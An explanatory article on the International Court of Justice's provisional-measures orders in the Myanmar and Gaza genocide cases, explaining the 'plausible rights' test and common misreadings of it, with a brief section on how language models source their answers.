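# How language models describe the World Court's provisional orders in the Myanmar and Gaza genocide cases

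## What are the two genocide cases, and where do they stand?

*The Gambia v. Myanmar* and *South Africa v. Israel* are lawsuits at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that newspapers often call the World Court. In each, one state accuses another of breaking the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that outlaws genocide. The Gambia's case concerns Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. South Africa's concerns Israel's conduct towards Palestinians in Gaza since October 2023. In its judgment of 19 November 2026 (the 2026 judgment), the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide. It has not decided the case against Israel.

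Early in both cases, the court found that certain rights under the Convention were "plausible" and issued an emergency order. It issued the order against Myanmar on 23 January 2020 (the 2020 order) and the one against Israel on 26 January 2024 (the January 2024 order). Many people took the finding about rights to mean that the court had found genocide plausible. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time of the January 2024 order, publicly corrected that reading in April 2024, and lawyers dispute how far her correction goes. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, what the court decided. Judging the answers requires knowing what the court does and in what order.

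### A court for states

The ICJ has fifteen judges, who settle legal disputes between states and give advisory opinions to UN bodies. Only states can be parties to these disputes. According to the ICJ's *The Court at a glance (flyer)*, the court has no prosecutor and cannot try individuals for war crimes or crimes against humanity. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that gathers evidence of crimes there, stressed in *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) that the case was about the government's responsibility under international law, not anyone's criminal guilt. The 2026 judgment imposes obligations on the country but does not convict any individual.

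National courts and the International Criminal Court (ICC) try individuals. The ICC is separate from the ICJ, and states set it up under a treaty called the Rome Statute. People often confuse the two courts because they sit in the same city and have nearly the same initials. An answer is wrong if it describes the ICJ indicting or convicting a politician. South Africa has turned to both courts over Gaza. On 9 November 2023, one of its officials told Israel's ambassador that South Africa meant to refer the situation to the ICC and call for an investigation of Israel's leaders. Seven weeks later, it sued the state of Israel at the ICJ.

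The ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. Here they did so by joining the Genocide Convention, whose Article IX sends disputes about the treaty to the court. Myanmar ratified the Convention in 1956. Israel ratified it in 1950 and South Africa joined in 1998, neither with a reservation to Article IX. Because the court's jurisdiction comes from the Convention, the judges can decide whether Israel broke that treaty, but they cannot rule generally on whether it broke the laws of war.

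Neither The Gambia nor South Africa claims to have been attacked. The court reasons that every party to the Convention has an interest in every other party's compliance, so any of them may sue.

### What counts as genocide

Article II of the Convention lists five acts:

- killing members of a group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, wholly or partly;
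- imposing measures to prevent births within the group;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

None of these acts is genocide unless whoever commits it intends to destroy all or part of "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". If a state is accused of destroying only part of a group, the court requires that part to be substantial. An army can kill a great many civilians, and commit grave crimes in doing so, without committing genocide. Most of the legal fight in both cases is about genocidal intent. Myanmar told the court that its 2017 campaign was a legitimate operation against insurgents. Israel says it is defending itself against Hamas, the armed group that led the attack of 7 October 2023.

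The Convention also gives states duties beyond not committing genocide. Under Article I they undertake "to prevent and to punish" it, and Article III extends the prohibition to conspiracy, direct and public incitement, attempt and complicity. A state can therefore lose a genocide case without having committed genocide, as Serbia did in 2007. The court held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The 2026 judgment against Myanmar was the first in which the court found that a state had itself committed genocide, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The court also found that Myanmar had violated its duties to prevent and punish genocide.

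### What each stage can decide

A case opens with an application, in which one state names a treaty, describes how it alleges another state broke it, and lists what it wants the court to declare. The court has not ruled on any of these claims at that point. South Africa's application ran to 84 pages, according to *Don't hold your breath*, an explainer for the South African newspaper Daily Maverick (O'Regan, 2026).

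The applicant can immediately ask for provisional measures, which are binding emergency orders that protect the rights in dispute until the court decides the case. South Africa filed on 29 December 2023, and the court heard both sides on 11 and 12 January and ruled on 26 January, four weeks after the filing. That is too short a time to try a genocide case, so the judges considered only preliminary questions. They asked whether the court appeared to have jurisdiction ("prima facie" jurisdiction), whether the rights South Africa wanted protected were at least plausible (the plausibility test), whether the requested measures were linked to those rights, and whether there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

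In its January 2024 order, the court did not decide whether Israel had violated the Convention. It can make such a finding "only at the stage of the examination of the merits" (ICJ, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2024).

The measures still bind the state. In the 2026 judgment, the court found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order, which required it to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. South Africa makes a wider complaint against Israel, but this is one party's allegation and not a ruling. On 25 August 2026, South Africa sent a dossier to the committee of judges that monitors the Gaza orders. Its foreign ministry, DIRCO, said in *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel's non-compliance* (2026) that Israel had not complied with the orders.

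The respondent can object that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the application is inadmissible. If these objections succeed outright, the case ends without a ruling on whether genocide took place. Rejecting them only allows the case to continue. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the ICJ rejected all four of Myanmar's objections: that The Gambia was not the real applicant, that it had no standing to sue, that Myanmar's reservation to another article of the Convention barred the case, and that no dispute existed between the two countries.

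At the merits stage, the court decides whether a state broke the law. The applicant files its full written case, called a memorial, and the respondent answers with a counter-memorial. Often the applicant then files a reply and the respondent a rejoinder. Hearings follow. In the Myanmar case they lasted about two and a half weeks, and the judges heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar. The court can rule on whether a state committed genocide only after these steps, and its judgment cannot be appealed.

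The last stage is reparation, where the court decides what the losing state owes. It may decide some of this in the merits judgment and leave the rest for later. The court has no police to enforce its judgments, but a state that thinks its opponent is ignoring one can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

### The two cases so far

The Myanmar dates below come from the chronology in IIMM's *ICJ*. The Gaza order dates come from the United Nations' *Annual Report of the International Court of Justice* (2024), and the upcoming deadlines come from the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026).

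| Stage | The Gambia v. Myanmar | South Africa v. Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 11 November 2019 | 29 December 2023 |
| Provisional measures | 23 January 2020 | 26 January, 28 March and 24 May 2024 |
| Objections to jurisdiction | Rejected on 22 July 2022 | In Israel's counter-memorial; no ruling yet |
| Written arguments | Complete in December 2024 | Memorial 28 October 2024; counter-memorial 12 March 2026; reply due 22 November 2027; rejoinder due 22 May 2029 |
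| Merits hearings | 12 to 29 January 2026 | None yet |
| Merits judgment | 19 November 2026: Myanmar committed genocide | None |
| Reparation | Compensation still to be fixed | None |

The Myanmar case grew out of a military campaign that began in August 2017, after an attack by a Rohingya insurgent group. The court put the number of Rohingya dead at about 10,000, and more than 700,000 people fled. The 2020 order told Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, restrain its army, preserve evidence and report back regularly. The order was unanimous, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). In the 2026 judgment, nine judges found genocide and six disagreed. Myanmar must now let displaced Rohingya return safely, investigate suspects and pay compensation, with the amount to be decided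 in a later phase. It has two years to report on what it has done.

In the Gaza case the court has issued three orders for provisional measures. The January 2024 order told Israel, among other things, to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to prevent and punish incitement, and to enable humanitarian aid. Its six measures passed by fifteen votes to two or sixteen to one. The votes add up to seventeen on a court of fifteen because each side had used its right to appoint an extra judge for the case. In March, as famine spread, the court ordered Israel to ensure the unhindered provision of food, water and medical supplies. In May it ordered Israel to halt any offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, that could inflict on Palestinians there conditions of life capable of destroying the group. All three orders remain in force.

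**The court has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.** It also has not made a final decision on whether it can hear the case. In January 2024 it held that it had jurisdiction prima facie, and Israel has since objected in its counter-memorial. The court's rules call for objections within three months of South Africa's memorial, which would have meant January 2025. Israel's came more than a year after that, so South Africa will answer them in its reply, alongside its arguments on genocide.

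The Gaza case is moving slowly, even for this court. Israel's counter-memorial was first due in July 2025, and the judges extended the deadline twice. South Africa then asked for a second written round, citing the complexity of the case and the length of Israel's filing, which The Jerusalem Post put at roughly 1,000 pages. Israel called the extra round unnecessary but wanted equal time if South Africa got eighteen months, according to JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa's genocide case*. The court gave each side eighteen months. The Jerusalem Post expects no hearing before late 2029, and perhaps not until 2030. The judges took almost ten months after the Myanmar hearings to deliver judgment, so a ruling in the Gaza case looks unlikely before the second half of 2030.

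The Myanmar judgment may well matter to the Gaza case. South Africa's foreign minister said it was of "great significance" to that case, and several of the lawyers Reuters interviewed for *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (The Straits Times, 2026) thought it would help South Africa's argument. But an ICJ judgment binds only the states in the case, and Israel was not a party to the Myanmar case.

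### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a vast amount of it, which can include news reports, court documents, encyclopaedias and forum arguments. Training produces a very large set of numbers rather than a library of documents, and the model uses those numbers to generate its answer one piece of a word at a time. Most of the training text dates from before a certain point, called the training cut-off. A model with a cut-off in early 2026 may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of the 2020 order and none of the 2026 judgment, so if it answers from training alone it will probably describe the Myanmar case as undecided. Many chatbots can also search the web, in which case the software fetches pages and adds their text to the user's question before the model answers. The answer then depends heavily on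 which pages the search returns. A search about Gaza might return the January 2024 order itself, or it might return O'Regan's explainer, which describes the court as finding it "plausible" that rights in Gaza were at risk. That wording combines two questions the judges considered separately, whether the rights were plausible and whether they were at risk. An answer can draw on both training and search, and a reader often cannot tell which sentences came from which.

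## What did the court decide when it called the rights "plausible"?

In each case, the court found two rights plausible: the right of a group to be protected from genocide, and the right of the suing state to insist that the other state obey the Genocide Convention. It did not decide whether anyone had violated those rights. It separately found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights, then ordered binding measures to protect them.

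Before it orders provisional measures, the court must find that it appears to have jurisdiction, that the applicant appears entitled to bring the claim (standing), that the rights claimed are plausible, that the requested measures are linked to those rights, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

The International Court of Justice took these points in turn in its January 2024 order, *South Africa v. Israel* (2024). It followed the same sequence as in its 2020 order, *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2020), and reused much of the wording. Both orders have 86 numbered paragraphs, which makes them easy to compare.

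### Jurisdiction and standing

To find jurisdiction at first sight, the court needs two states that have joined the treaty, a dispute between them about it, and a complaint about acts that the treaty could cover. Myanmar and Israel both denied that there was a dispute. Myanmar said The Gambia was a proxy for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, and that a month was too short to expect a reply to the diplomatic note The Gambia had sent in October 2019. Israel said South Africa had sued without giving it a reasonable chance to respond, and had ignored its offer of a meeting. The court relied mainly on the governments' public statements. The Gambia and Myanmar had contradicted each other at the UN General Assembly in September 2019. South Africa had accused Israel there in December 2023, and Israel's foreign ministry had published a document that month rejecting the accusation. In both cases,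 the court found this enough to establish a dispute for the time being.

In paragraph 30 of the January 2024 order, the International Court of Justice held that at least some of the acts South Africa alleged "appear to be capable of falling within the provisions of the Convention". This holding concerns the kind of act alleged. Article II lists killing members of a group, so the Convention covers an allegation that Israel killed Palestinians in order to destroy them as a group, whether or not the allegation is true. It would not cover a complaint about fishing quotas. In the same paragraph, the court left any finding of a violation to the merits stage.

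In paragraph 30 of the 2020 order, the International Court of Justice said nearly the same thing but added that a finding of violation "notably depends" on assessing whether there was an intent to destroy the Rohingya. The court left that clause out in 2024, although Israel had argued that its acts fell outside the Convention because South Africa had not shown genocidal intent even at first sight. The court found jurisdiction without discussing that argument.

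Myanmar challenged The Gambia's standing in 2020, but Israel did not later challenge South Africa's. Myanmar accepted that The Gambia had an interest in Myanmar's compliance with the Convention, but argued that only a state specially affected by the events could sue. It said that state was Bangladesh, to which the Rohingya had fled, and pointed out that Bangladesh's declaration about Article IX prevented it from suing. The court disagreed because any party to the Convention may sue.

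### The plausibility test

Provisional measures exist to preserve rights that the court may later decide belong to one of the parties. If an asserted right has no serious basis in law, the court has no reason to restrict the other state for years to preserve it. The court therefore requires, in paragraph 35 of the January 2024 order, that the asserted rights be "at least plausible", and adds in paragraph 36 that it need not determine definitively whether they exist. In both paragraphs "plausible" describes rights, and neither mentions a plausible violation. The court did not define the word or attach a probability to it.

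South Africa and Israel disagreed about what the test involved. South Africa said its rights were plausible because they were "grounded in a possible interpretation" of the Convention, and added that the evidence justified a plausible claim of genocidal acts as well. Israel replied that declaring the rights plausible was not enough, and that the court also had to consider the alleged facts, including whether there was a possible breach. It argued that neither its conduct nor its officials' statements supported a "plausible inference" of genocidal intent. The court did not say which account it preferred.

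In paragraph 45, the International Court of Justice first said that the Palestinians appeared to be a protected group and that the more than two million in Gaza formed a substantial part of it. It then reviewed the facts in paragraphs 46 to 53, relying almost entirely on United Nations sources. According to the figures it cited, by 24 January 2024 the war had killed 25,700 Palestinians, destroyed or damaged more than 360,000 housing units and displaced about 1.7 million people. The court cautioned that nobody could independently verify these figures. It quoted the UN's head of humanitarian affairs, who called Gaza "a place of death and despair", and the World Health Organization, which reported that 93 per cent of the population faced crisis levels of hunger.

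The court also took note of statements by Israeli officials. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, had announced a "complete siege" and told troops that they were fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog had said that "an entire nation" was responsible, though in the same remarks he insisted that Israel was following international law. Israel Katz, then energy minister, had written that Gaza's civilians would receive no water until they left the world. The court also cited a press release in which 37 UN human rights experts said they were alarmed by "discernibly genocidal and dehumanising rhetoric". The judges did not say whether they agreed with the experts, or what they thought the officials had meant.

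The finding comes in paragraph 54. The court considered these facts and circumstances "sufficient to conclude" that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, and it named two:

- the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide and from the related acts in Article III, such as incitement and complicity;
- the right of South Africa to seek Israel's compliance with the Convention.

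Summaries tend to leave out South Africa's own right to seek compliance, but it helps clarify what the paragraph means. The court used the word "plausible" for both rights, and "plausible genocide" makes no sense as a description of a right to seek compliance.

The Convention plainly protects national and ethnic groups from genocide, so it is not obvious why the judges needed a death toll and a minister's speech to call that right plausible. This is a large part of why lawyers dispute what paragraph 54 implies.

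### How the court answered Myanmar on intent

Myanmar pressed the question of intent harder in 2020 than Israel did four years later. According to the International Court of Justice's account of the hearing, Myanmar did not really address whether The Gambia's rights were plausible. It said the court should ask whether The Gambia's *claims* were plausible, and that a plausible claim of genocide must include evidence of genocidal intent. Because the accusation was so grave, Myanmar argued, the court should ask whether it was plausible that genocidal intent was the *only* inference the evidence allowed. Under this test, if the evidence allowed some other explanation, the claim would fail and the court should order no measures against Myanmar.

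The Gambia objected that this would turn an emergency hearing into a trial. It argued that the acts were at least plausibly genocidal, even if some of them might also count as other crimes.

In paragraphs 53 to 55, the court reviewed the facts. Myanmar had conceded that its forces might have used disproportionate force in some cases and failed to distinguish clearly enough between fighters and civilians. The UN General Assembly had condemned the campaign. A UN fact-finding mission had reported "reasonable grounds" to conclude that serious crimes warranting investigation, including genocide, had taken place. It had also concluded that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present.

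The court answered Myanmar in paragraph 56. It said that provisional measures are meant to protect each side's rights until the final decision, so the exceptional gravity of the allegations was not "a decisive factor" requiring it to determine at that stage whether genocidal intent existed. It held that the facts were sufficient to make the rights plausible, and described the rights of the Rohingya and The Gambia in much the same terms it would later use for those of the Palestinians and South Africa.

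The court refused to require proof of genocidal intent before ordering emergency protection, and it did not find that Myanmar had such intent. But Myanmar had asked the judges to decide only whether an inference of intent was plausible, and the court did not directly say whether it had done so. The facts it relied on included the UN mission's conclusion about intent, so it had not excluded the subject from its reasoning.

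The judges did determine intent in the 2026 judgment. According to the table of contents the ICJ published with it, they devoted 96 paragraphs to genocidal intent, ten more than the whole 2020 order contains.

The January 2024 order has no equivalent of the first sentence of paragraph 56 in the 2020 order. The court also called "the rights claimed by The Gambia" plausible in 2020, but only "at least some of the rights" South Africa claimed in 2024. Neither difference means that the court called genocide itself plausible.

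### The link and the risk

The link requirement keeps a state from using a plausible right to obtain an unrelated order. In 2020 the court found that three of The Gambia's requests, on preventing genocide, restraining armed forces and preserving evidence, were by their nature aimed at protecting the rights it had found plausible. The Gambia also asked that Myanmar be ordered to admit UN investigators, but the court thought this unnecessary. In 2024 Israel argued that suspending its military operations would protect a right that could never be the basis for a judgment under the Convention. The court found a link for "at least some" of South Africa's requests but did not say which.

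The last condition has two parts. The harm, which the court calls "prejudice", must be irreparable, meaning that a later judgment could not undo it. It must also be urgent, meaning that acts causing the harm could "occur at any moment" before the final decision. In both cases, the court held that harm to the right to be protected from genocide could be irreparable. To assess urgency, it looked at current conditions. About 600,000 Rohingya remained in Myanmar's Rakhine State in September 2019, and the court noted the UN mission's conclusion that they were still at serious risk of genocide. Myanmar answered that it was working to bring refugees home and hold its soldiers accountable. The court considered this insufficient and remarked that Myanmar had shown no concrete measures aimed specifically at recognising the right of the Rohingya to exist as a protected group.

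In January 2024 Israel's lawyers, who had evidently read that passage, told the court that Israel had taken concrete measures "aimed specifically at recognizing and ensuring" the right of Palestinian civilians in Gaza to exist, and listed bakeries, water pipelines and field hospitals. The court found that the humanitarian situation was catastrophic and at serious risk of getting worse. It said in paragraph 73 that steps like Israel's were "to be encouraged" but did not remove the risk, and concluded in paragraph 74 that there was "a real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice to the rights it had found plausible.

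Before reaching that conclusion, the court repeated in paragraph 62 that it was not establishing breaches of the Convention and could not make definitive findings of fact. The risk finding is still substantial, and an answer that reports only "plausible rights" understates the order. An answer can accurately say that the court found a risk to the Palestinians' right to be protected from genocide. Saying that the court "found a risk of genocide" goes slightly beyond the text, because the judges did not use those words for their own finding in either order, although it is hard to see what could irreparably harm that right except genocide or one of the related acts.

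### What the court ordered in 2020 and January 2024

The court can order different measures from the ones a state requests, and it did so in both cases. The Gambia requested six measures, and the court ordered four. South Africa requested nine, and the court ordered six. The court did not grant South Africa's first request, that Israel immediately suspend military operations in Gaza.

| Subject | 2020 order (every measure unanimous) | January 2024 order |
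|---|---|---|
| Preventing genocide | Take all measures within its power to prevent Article II acts against the Rohingya | The same, for Palestinians in Gaza (15–2) |
| Armed forces | Ensure that the military, irregular units and others under its control commit no genocide, conspiracy, incitement, attempt or complicity | Ensure with immediate effect that the military commits none of the Article II acts listed (15–2) |
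| Incitement | No separate measure | Prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide (16–1) |
| Humanitarian aid | No measure | Enable urgently needed basic services and aid (16–1) |
| Evidence | Prevent its destruction and ensure its preservation | The same (15–2) |
| Reports to the court | Within four months, then every six months until the final decision | One report, within one month (15–2) |

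The measure on preventing genocide does not cover every killing of civilians. It is easy to misread as a ban on killing because it lists the first four Article II acts, beginning with killing. But in paragraph 78 of the January 2024 order, the court recalled that these acts fall within Article II when someone commits them with intent to destroy the group.

The votes are also easy to misread. The judges voted on the measures in the final paragraph of each order, not separately on whether the rights were plausible or whether genocide was. An answer that the court found genocide plausible "by 15 votes to 2" is therefore wrong, because that was the count on four of the measures in the Gaza order. In the Myanmar case in 2020, all 17 judges supported all four measures, including Claus Kress, whom Myanmar had chosen as its extra judge. In the Gaza case in January 2024, Julia Sebutinde voted against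 all six measures, though she had supported every measure against Myanmar. Aharon Barak, whom Israel had chosen, voted for the measures on incitement and aid and against the other four.

Provisional measures from the International Court of Justice are binding, but readers may mistake them for advice because the court "indicates" them, which is the verb in its Statute. In paragraph 83 of the January 2024 order, the court recalled that its orders have "binding effect" and create international legal obligations for the state concerned. The 2020 order contains the same statement in paragraph 84, based on a 2001 judgment in a case between Germany and the United States. A state can therefore break international law by ignoring an order, whatever the court later decides about genocide. In the next paragraph of each order, the court adds that its decision does not prejudge the merits or even its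 jurisdiction.

### What the later Gaza orders added

South Africa returned to the court on 12 February 2024, asking it to act on developments in Rafah. Four days later the court declined to add measures, saying that those already in force covered Rafah. South Africa made another request on 6 March. According to Diakonia's *The ICJ's Second Order on Provisional Measures* (2024), the court then had to decide whether the situation had changed enough to justify modifying the January measures, and it found that it had, because famine in Gaza had become a reality and not only a risk.

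In the order of 28 March, the International Court of Justice (2024) reaffirmed the January measures by fourteen votes to two. It unanimously ordered Israel to ensure "the unhindered provision at scale" of basic services and aid, in full co-operation with the United Nations, including by opening more land crossings and keeping them open as long as necessary. It also ordered Israel, by fifteen votes to one, to ensure that its military did not violate the Palestinians' rights under the Convention, including by blocking aid, and to report within a month. Diakonia notes that Israel now had to "ensure" aid, a heavier duty than the January requirement to "enable" it. Sebutinde, who had opposed every measure in January, voted for the new ones. South Africa had also wanted orders addressed to everyone fighting in Gaza and to all the other parties to the Convention, but the court refused because it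 can bind only the states in the case. As in January, it did not order Israel to suspend its operations, although seven judges wrote separately that a halt was needed.

Israel's ground offensive in Rafah began on 7 May and had displaced about 800,000 people by 18 May. In its order of 24 May, *South Africa v. Israel* (2024), the International Court of Justice found that the offensive created "a further risk" to the plausible rights. By thirteen votes to two, it reaffirmed the earlier measures and added three. Israel had to keep the Rafah crossing open for aid and give access to Gaza to investigators mandated by UN bodies to look into allegations of genocide, a measure similar to a request the court had turned down in the Myanmar case. Israel also had to stop its offensive in Rafah, and any other action there, "which may inflict" on Palestinians in Gaza living conditions that could destroy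 the group in whole or in part. The clause beginning "which may inflict" may describe the whole offensive, so that all of it must stop, or it may limit the duty to operations that could have that effect. South Africa had asked for an end to military operations everywhere in Gaza and a complete withdrawal, but the court ordered neither.

In March and May 2024, the judges saw "no reason to revisit" their January finding that the rights were plausible, so they examined plausibility only once in the Gaza case. The later orders rest on worsening conditions and are not second and third findings about genocide. In both, the court also said it was making no finding on whether Israel had complied with the earlier orders.

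### Three sentences that look alike

The court's finding differs by only a few words from two statements that it did not make:

- The right to be protected from genocide is plausible.
- It is plausible that genocide is occurring.
- Genocide is occurring.

A group can have a right that nobody is violating. The Welsh, for example, have a right to be protected from genocide, because they are a national group and the United Kingdom is a party to the Convention. That right is more than plausible, but its existence does not suggest that genocide is plausibly under way in Wales. Concluding that a genocide is plausible requires a further premise about what the state is doing and why. One could argue that the judges accepted such a premise when they reviewed the facts in paragraphs 46 to 53, but that would be an argument about what they implied, and the sentence about the right does not establish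 it.

A plausible accusation also doesn't have to be true. Two incompatible explanations of the same military campaign can both be plausible, such as that an army meant to destroy a people and that it meant only to drive them out. The court needs much stronger proof to find genocide at the merits stage, and judges who have heard all the evidence can still disagree. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the six judges who dissented in 2026 thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what Myanmar's forces had done.

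People were confusing plausible rights with a plausible claim well before the Gaza case. The International Court of Justice carefully titled its press release on the 2020 Myanmar order *The Court indicates provisional measures in order to preserve certain rights* (2020). On the same day, LexBlog's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Prevent Further Genocide of Rohingya* (2020) said that the court had found "a plausible claim". Myanmar had asked the court to test the claim. The word "further" in that headline also implies that genocide had already happened, which the court did not find until almost seven years later.

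The court did not later find every violation that its provisional order had guarded against. The right that the court called plausible in 2020 included the Rohingya's protection from incitement to genocide, and the order required Myanmar to keep its forces from inciting genocide. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* records that in 2026 the judges decided, by fourteen votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

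## Is "plausible genocide" a misreading?

"Plausible genocide" is a misreading of what the judges wrote. In both orders, they applied the word "plausible" to rights and never to genocide itself. Lawyers still disagree about whether the court could have found those rights plausible without also thinking the accusation plausible. On the rights reading, the court found only the asserted rights plausible, while on the claim reading it also found, openly or by implication, that the accusation of genocide was plausible. Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it issued the January 2024 Gaza order, endorsed the rights reading on television three months later.

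### What Donoghue said

Stephen Sackur interviewed Donoghue, who had recently retired from the court, for the BBC programme HARDtalk, broadcast on 25 April 2024. UN Watch's *ICJ president shows Ken Roth lied* includes a transcript of the exchange. UN Watch, a campaign group, used the clip to attack a human rights advocate who had been repeating the phrase "plausible case of genocide". The title is polemical, but the transcript of Donoghue's answer matches the one in UK Lawyers for Israel's *ICJ President confirms it did not find there is a plausible case*.

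Sackur, who said he was not a lawyer, asked if the judges had mainly been deciding whether Israel's actions in Gaza gave rise to a plausible genocide case that they should take up. He then suggested the answer, saying "you quite clearly decided that there was a plausible case".

Donoghue replied that the test is "the plausibility of the rights that are asserted by the applicant". She said the court had found the Palestinians' right to protection from genocide plausible and had accepted that South Africa was entitled to bring the claim. The court "then looked at the facts as well", she said, but "it didn't decide that the claim of genocide was plausible". She said she was correcting something the media often got wrong. She added that the court had emphasised a risk of irreparable harm to the Palestinians' right, and she rejected the shorthand that there was "a plausible case of genocide".

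An account of the interview that leaves out the risk makes the order sound much weaker than Donoghue did. She did not say that the court had found the accusation implausible. *ICJ ex-President*, the BBC's programme page for the interview, reports that she had hoped the order would help free the hostages and end the tragedy in Gaza, and that she found what had happened since "disappointing". She also hoped that the order had put lawyers inside the Israeli government in a better position to urge changes in the army's behaviour.

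Donoghue's answer was less precise than the order on one point. In paragraph 54, the court found plausible South Africa's right to seek Israel's compliance with the Genocide Convention. She described this as a right to present a claim in court, which is closer to standing, a condition the court had dealt with separately. The BBC's *What did ICJ ruling mean in South Africa's genocide case against Israel?*, an explainer from May 2024, departed further from the order. It reported her as saying that the ruling's purpose was to declare that South Africa had a right to bring its case, when the purpose was to decide whether to order emergency measures.

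### How far the shorthand had spread

In the same explainer, the BBC acknowledged that UN press releases, campaign groups' statements and many media outlets, "including the BBC", had said the court found the genocide claim plausible. Sackur had used this reading minutes before Donoghue corrected it, telling viewers in his introduction that the court had "overwhelmingly found there was a plausible case to answer", as UK Lawyers for Israel noted. The BBC's short summary of the interview, *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel*, reports the correction accurately. But the BBC's programme page said the court had "voted" that it was plausible that Israel's actions might violate the Convention, although the judges had held no such vote.

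The phrase had started circulating within hours of the order. On the evening of 26 January, the Indian legal news site LiveLaw reported on a declaration by Dalveer Bhandari, one of the judges. Its headline, *Indian Judge At ICJ Supports Order Against Israel* (2024), goes on to say that the scale of Israel's operations "Indicates Plausibility Of Genocide", but Bhandari had written about the plausibility of rights. Six days after the order, Prashad (2024) wrote in *Gaza* that the court had found "plausible" evidence that Israel was conducting a genocide, and cited paragraph 54. In that paragraph, the court applies the word to rights, not evidence.

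Specialists used the shorthand too. Galand and Muller both teach international law at Maastricht University. Their post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *The ICJ's Findings on Plausible Genocide in Gaza*, quotes paragraph 54 accurately in its opening lines and then refers to the court's "finding that genocide in Gaza is 'plausible'". They can hardly have missed the word "rights", so they presumably thought the finding about rights implied a finding about the accusation.

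In Britain the wording became part of an argument about arms sales. On 3 April 2024 several hundred lawyers, including four former Supreme Court justices, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking him to stop arms sales to Israel. They referred to "a plausible risk of genocide". The next day the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg published a post headed "Lawyers' letter based on error". UK Lawyers for Israel, an advocacy group, then wrote its own letter, which eventually gathered about 1,370 signatures, including two from former Supreme Court justices. The leading signatories of the first letter replied on 9 April, and the group responded on 12 April. The BBC reported that many on the first side dismissed the group's distinction as "empty wordplay".

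On 24 April a House of Commons committee heard from both sides. Lord Sumption, one of the four former justices, said UK Lawyers for Israel was suggesting that the court had merely accepted, "as a matter of abstract law", that the people of Gaza had a right not to be subjected to genocide. He called that proposition "barely arguable". The group's Natasha Hausdorff replied that reading the order as finding a plausible risk that Israel was committing genocide "disregards the Court's unambiguous statements".

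Donoghue's interview aired the following day. UK Lawyers for Israel claimed vindication and called on Sumption and his colleagues to apologise. Donoghue had contradicted anyone who said the court had found a plausible case of genocide. But Sumption was disputing the claim that the judges had considered only abstract law, and Donoghue did not defend that claim. She said they had looked at the facts as well. She did not discuss the first letter's phrase, "plausible risk of genocide", although her own description of the risk was narrower.

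### Where the plausibility test came from

The court's Statute lets it indicate provisional measures when it considers that "circumstances so require", and does not mention plausibility. Many lawyers thought that the judges should simply assume, when deciding on these measures, that the applicant's rights existed. That assumption became harder to defend after the 2001 *LaGrand* judgment, which held that the court's provisional orders are binding, because a state might now have to change its behaviour for years to protect a right that did not exist.

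Judge Ronny Abraham addressed the problem in 2006, in *Pulp Mills*, when Argentina asked the court to order Uruguay to suspend its authorisations for mills on a shared river. The court refused. Abraham agreed with the result but thought the judges should have examined Argentina's rights. In his view, the court could not give a state orders without "some minimum review" of whether the claimed rights existed and whether they were in danger of violation. As *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* (2018) recounts, he sketched two versions of that review. In the easier version, the right must be "not patently non-existent" and its infringement "not manifestly to be ruled out". In the stricter one, the applicant must show some degree of probability on both points. Abraham did not choose between them. Both versions cover the other state's conduct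 as well as the applicant's right, so the present disagreement dates back to the beginning.

The court adopted the word "plausible" in 2009, in *Belgium v. Senegal*, and at first applied it only to the right a state claimed. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, under the Convention against Torture. The court held that Belgium's rights were plausible because they were "grounded in a possible interpretation" of that treaty. It did not ask whether Senegal had plausibly broken the treaty. In several cases up to 2014, the court examined only whether the asserted right had a plausible legal basis.

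The court began to look at facts in 2016, when Equatorial Guinea complained that France had violated its diplomatic premises in Paris. The judges considered whether Equatorial Guinea had plausibly been using the building as an embassy. The next year Ukraine accused Russia of violating a treaty against the financing of terrorism. An offence under that treaty requires intention or knowledge, and the court held that Ukraine had not supplied enough evidence "to find it plausible that these elements are present". Ukraine undoubtedly had rights under the treaty, but its request under the treaty failed because of the evidence about state of mind. This makes the 2017 order the best precedent for the claim reading in a genocide case.

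*Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* concludes from these cases that the test had grown to cover the claim of breach. It also argues that a test of rights alone is of little use in a treaty case. If a treaty in force grants a right to the state that is suing, the right exists, and the judges don't need to decide whether it is plausible. Such a test is useful only when the law itself is uncertain.

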